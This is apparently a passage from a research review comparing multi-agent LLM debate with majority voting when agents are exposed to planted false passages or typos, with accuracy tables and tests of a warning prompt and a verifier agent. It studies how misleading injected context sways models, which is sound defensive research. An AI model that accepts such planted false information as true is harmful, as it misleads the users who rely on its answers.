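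The rate did fall on the two easier sets, GSM8K and MultiArith. This may not mean that larger votes resisted the damage better, because random sampling changes some answers between two runs on the same clean question, and larger votes make such changes rarer. Comparing two clean runs would show how much of the fall this accounts for.

One of the misspelled problems shows how samples can share an error. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four for muffins and sells the rest at $2 each, which earns her $18. In the misspelled version, "with four" became "Width four". The model treated the muffins as irrelevant and answered $26. Other samples that read the same text are likely to leave out the same four eggs, and Alavi and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to repeated failures of this kind.

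Unlike in Tran and Kiela's corruption test, the typos here are in the question itself, so the model has no clean copy to return to. Typos are not false claims, though, and the study did not include debate, so its results concern only the limits of voting.

### Two or three exposed agents

Becker and colleagues tested false claims directly. They exposed either two or all three agents to the claims and ran a matched vote over three samples for each case. ETHICS questions require a moral judgment and WinoGrande questions require the word that completes a sentence, both with two options. CWQ (Complex Web Questions) contains factual questions with free-form answers. A debate's final answer was either the result of a vote among the agents or the last speaker's answer.

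| Debate minus matched vote (points) | Two exposed, agents vote | Two exposed, last speaker decides | Three exposed, agents vote | Three exposed, last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, ETHICS | +21.1 | +23.7 | +24.0 | +28.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, WinoGrande | +14.2 | +15.3 | +5.5 | +12.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, CWQ | +19.4 | +28.6 | +17.7 | +26.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ETHICS | +14.0 | +13.2 | +12.9 | +12.9 |
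| GPT-OSS-120B, WinoGrande | +12.0 | +12.0 | +9.8 | +9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, CWQ | +13.3 | +13.3 | +11.2 | +11.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ETHICS | +21.1 | +21.1 | +11.1 | +17.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, WinoGrande | −7.1 | −4.9 | −6.9 | −5.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, CWQ | −1.0 | +2.0 | +6.1 | +8.8 |

Debate beat the matched vote in 31 of the 36 comparisons, by up to 24 points when the agents voted and up to 29 when the last speaker decided. The results with two exposed agents come from one run and the results with three exposed agents come from three runs, but most of the gaps are too large to attribute to chance. GLM's samples produced unreadable answers more often than its debates did, but excluding those answers changes its gains by at most one point.

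Part of debate's advantage arises because a vote fails abruptly when the majority changes sides. With Llama on ETHICS, the matched vote fell from 87.7% with one exposed sample to 35.1% with two, while debate fell from 80.7% to 56.1%. Debate made the outcome depend less on which side had the majority, which hurt the group when most members were unexposed and helped when most were exposed.

Llama on WinoGrande is the exception. This may be because, of the six pairings of a model with a two-option task, it is the only one in which an exposed sample was still right more than half the time (58%), so a majority vote could still improve on a single sample. Debate with a final vote still scored seven to eight points below voting alone when Llama's votes were repeated at the lower temperature used in its debates. These losses are less certain than the largest gains, and none remains significant after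 a correction for the study's 72 comparisons.

By the same reasoning, voting should fail less often in practice than in these tests, which used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading. On the two-option tasks, the passages without that confirmation lowered a single agent's accuracy only a third to a seventh as much. Many false passages would therefore leave the right answer more probable than the wrong one, and extra votes would still help.

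### Fifteen exposed samples

A three-sample vote uses far fewer tokens than a debate, so Becker and colleagues also ran a vote over fifteen samples, all exposed to the false passage. A debate contains nine contributions over three turns, or fifteen if ties extend it to the five-turn limit, plus the final answers and votes. If each sample uses as many tokens as in the three-sample vote, fifteen samples use about 4,500 to 24,000 tokens per question, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for a debate. This is the closest the study comes to matching a debate's token use.

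| Accuracy (%) | One exposed sample | Fifteen exposed samples | Debate, all exposed, agents vote | One unexposed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, ETHICS | 23.0 | 14.9 | 44.2 | 87.3 |
| GLM, WinoGrande | 34.5 | 36.1 | 45.7 | 80.4 |
| GLM, CWQ | 7.4 | 4.1 | 26.5 | 42.4 |
| GPT-OSS, ETHICS | 32.1 | 31.6 | 43.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-OSS, WinoGrande | 38.6 | 38.8 | 48.1 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS, CWQ | 19.4 | 16.3 | 30.3 | 52.7 |
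| Llama, ETHICS | 32.6 | 32.5 | 43.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama, WinoGrande | 58.4 | 59.0 | 51.7 | 84.2 |
| Llama, CWQ | 31.5 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 53.3 |

Debate beat the fifteen-sample vote in eight of the nine rows, by 9 to 29 points. Debate probably still used more tokens, but that is a weaker objection here than in most comparisons, because fifteen samples never scored as much as two points more than one sample. The votes were already close to the limit set by each model's most probable answers, so more samples would have changed little. GLM on ETHICS comes closest to the steep decline in the theory, as its accuracy fell from 23.0% with one sample to 14.9% with fifteen.

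The fifteen-sample vote and the debates used different settings. The samples used a temperature of 0.8, while the debates used 1.0 for GLM and GPT-OSS and 0.6 for Llama. The vote was run once and the debates three times. The vote also counted a question as wrong if no answer won a majority. This rarely matters with two options, but on CWQ two samples can give the same answer in different words. With three samples, no two answers had identical wording on 23 to 58% of CWQ questions. The three-sample vote used the first answer in such cases. Debate led that vote on CWQ by 18, 11 and 6 points for GLM, GPT-OSS and Llama, compared with 22, 14 and 10 points against the fifteen-sample vote.

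None of these debates came close to restoring the accuracy lost to the false passage. When all three agents had read it, debate scored 16 to 45 points below a single sample from a model that had not. Adding more exposed agents did not clearly help. On WinoGrande, debates among five exposed agents scored 49.7% with Llama, 36.6% with GLM and 51.4% with GPT-OSS. Unreadable final answers explain much of GLM's low score.

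### What could explain the recovery

When all three agents have read the passage, no agent has better information than the others, so debate's lead needs another explanation. On the two-option tasks, debate may have made the answers more random. All six debate scores on those tasks lie between 43% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Added randomness would raise a voting score of 20% and lower one of 59%, and the results fit this pattern, including Llama's loss on WinoGrande.

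Randomness cannot explain the gains on CWQ, because a guess among all possible answers would almost never be right. But those gains depend on the baseline's prompt. The samples in the vote used the debate's task instructions, but Becker and colleagues also tested a single exposed agent with a plainer prompt. The plainer prompt gave the question, presented the passage as extra information, and asked for a clear and accurate answer.

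| Exposed on CWQ (%) | One sample, debate's instructions | One answer, plain prompt | Debate, agents vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 7.4 | 21.4 | 26.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 19.4 | 38.8 | 30.3 |
| Llama | 31.5 | 51.0 | 37.4 |

For GPT-OSS and Llama, a single answer to a plain prompt scored higher than a debate among three agents. Each score comes from only 98 questions, so GPT-OSS's gap may be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for Llama's gap of nearly 14 points. On ETHICS, the plain prompt did worse than the debate's instructions with all three models, so the plain prompt is not a better baseline in general. The choice of prompt could still change the result of a comparison on factual questions.

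The passage also appeared in different positions. In an exposed sample's prompt it was the last line, just after the question, while in an exposed debater's prompt it was inside the role description, followed by the current draft answer and the discussion so far. The passage may have less influence in the debater's prompt for this reason, in which case some of debate's apparent recovery would come from the prompt's layout.

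Finally, a model might start to doubt the passage on a second reading, even without its peers. The study has no solo-revision control, so it cannot rule this out.

If the peers did matter, exposed agents must have abandoned wrong answers that most of the group held. For GLM on ETHICS, one exposed sample was right 23% of the time. Three such samples would include a right answer on at most 1 − 0.77³ = 54% of the questions, and on fewer if they tended to err together. Debate scored 44%. If the debaters' opening answers were like those samples, the group must have settled on the right answer for most of the questions where any member started with it, or found right answers that no member started with.

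### How often agents leave a wrong majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, measured how often agents abandon a wrong majority in logic puzzles. Each player in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents must work out every player's role from the players' statements and a hint. Each agent first proposes a full solution alone. The agents then discuss one player at a time, and each may revise its solution after each discussion. Finally, the team votes on each player's role, and a separate model settles ties.

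None of the agents received false information, so any wrong majority came from their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that were in a wrong majority before a discussion ended with the right role in 34.4% of cases, and GPT-5 mini agents did so in 30.0%. In one of the teams, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents did so in only 3.6% of cases. Agents in a correct majority ended with the right role more than 97% of the time.

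These rates are similar to those for exposed agents on WinoGrande. In Becker and colleagues' five-agent debates, 10 to 36% of the exposed agents that started with a wrong answer had the right one by their last turn. Ferreira and colleagues found higher rates for mixed teams, but they counted team decisions instead of individual agents.

Wu and colleagues found that reversals of a wrong majority were rare but had the strongest positive link with a team's final score, and that this link was stronger in larger puzzles. Part of the link is built into the measure, because an agent that changes a wrong role to the right one directly improves the solution. They also found that agents corrected themselves far more often when they followed sound arguments. The model that judged soundness had the puzzle's solution in its prompt, so it may have rated arguments as sound partly because they led to the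 right answer.

The teams improved a great deal over the course of a debate:

| Puzzles solved by the team (%) | Opening answers | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Four players | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Six players | 6.0 | 46.7 |
| Eight players | 3.3 | 36.0 |

These gains are among the largest in the literature on debate, but the study has no baseline of equal length. Each agent gives an opening solution, argues and revises once for every player, and then gives a final solution. A team of three therefore produces 30 responses for a four-player puzzle and 54 for an eight-player one. Agents that revised alone through the same sequence of players might also have solved many more puzzles, because the procedure makes them check the solution one role at a time.

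### A one-sentence warning

Becker and colleagues also tried to make exposed agents more skeptical. To every agent's instructions, they added a note warning that any extra information might be unreliable and that the agent should check it against its own knowledge and the task. The note requires no additional responses.

When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in every pairing of model and task except Llama on CWQ, eight of the nine. Accuracy rose by up to 18 points when the agents voted and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. When one agent had read the passage, the warning helped only on WinoGrande and, for GPT-OSS, on ETHICS, by 6 to 10 points. In the other cases, the two agents that hadn't read the passage already protected the group.

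A warning could also make agents doubt true information. To test for this, the researchers ran debates in which the passage supported the right answer and debates with no passage. The warning changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points when the agents voted, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The tests had 98 to 148 questions each, so they could easily miss a loss of a few points. Such a loss would matter on factual questions, where a true passage raised the accuracy of a single Llama or GLM agent by about 18 points. Discarding all outside text as a defense would give up that gain.

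The second defense was a verifier, an extra agent that read the debate just before the final vote. It listed each claim that the question did not support and noted whether the claim seemed plausible or doubtful. The agents received this list before giving their final answers. The verifier changed 2 to 25% of the groups' answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on ETHICS by seven points for Llama and eight for GLM.

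Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to timing, because the agents had already stated their solutions when the list arrived. The verifier's instructions may also have contributed. A factual question provides almost no support for the facts needed to answer it, so the list would include true background facts along with the false passage. The researchers tested the verifier with only one exposed agent, which left fewer errors to correct, so it remains unclear whether the verifier would help when every agent is exposed.

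### A vote with the same warning

The researchers tested the warning on debates, where it succeeded, but what it would do for one model remains an open question. The main comparison between debate and voting included no warning on either side. A fair test of whether a group resists false information better than one model would put the same warning in every prompt, including those for the samples in the vote.

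The warning could help voting more than it helps a single sample. Suppose it raised an exposed sample's accuracy from 30% to 55% on every two-option question. A majority of three independent votes would then be right 57% of the time instead of 22%, and a majority of fifteen would be right 65% of the time instead of 5%. Real gains would be smaller because questions differ, but they would also come from questions where the warning makes the right answer the most probable one again, so that extra votes correct the error instead of reinforcing it.

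The warning might instead lower the probability of the false answer without making the right answer the most probable. Adding votes would then still tend to produce the error, and debate could still outperform voting. The outcome depends on the share of questions on which a warned model's most probable answer is correct. Fifteen warned samples per question would estimate this share well, probably using fewer tokens than a debate.
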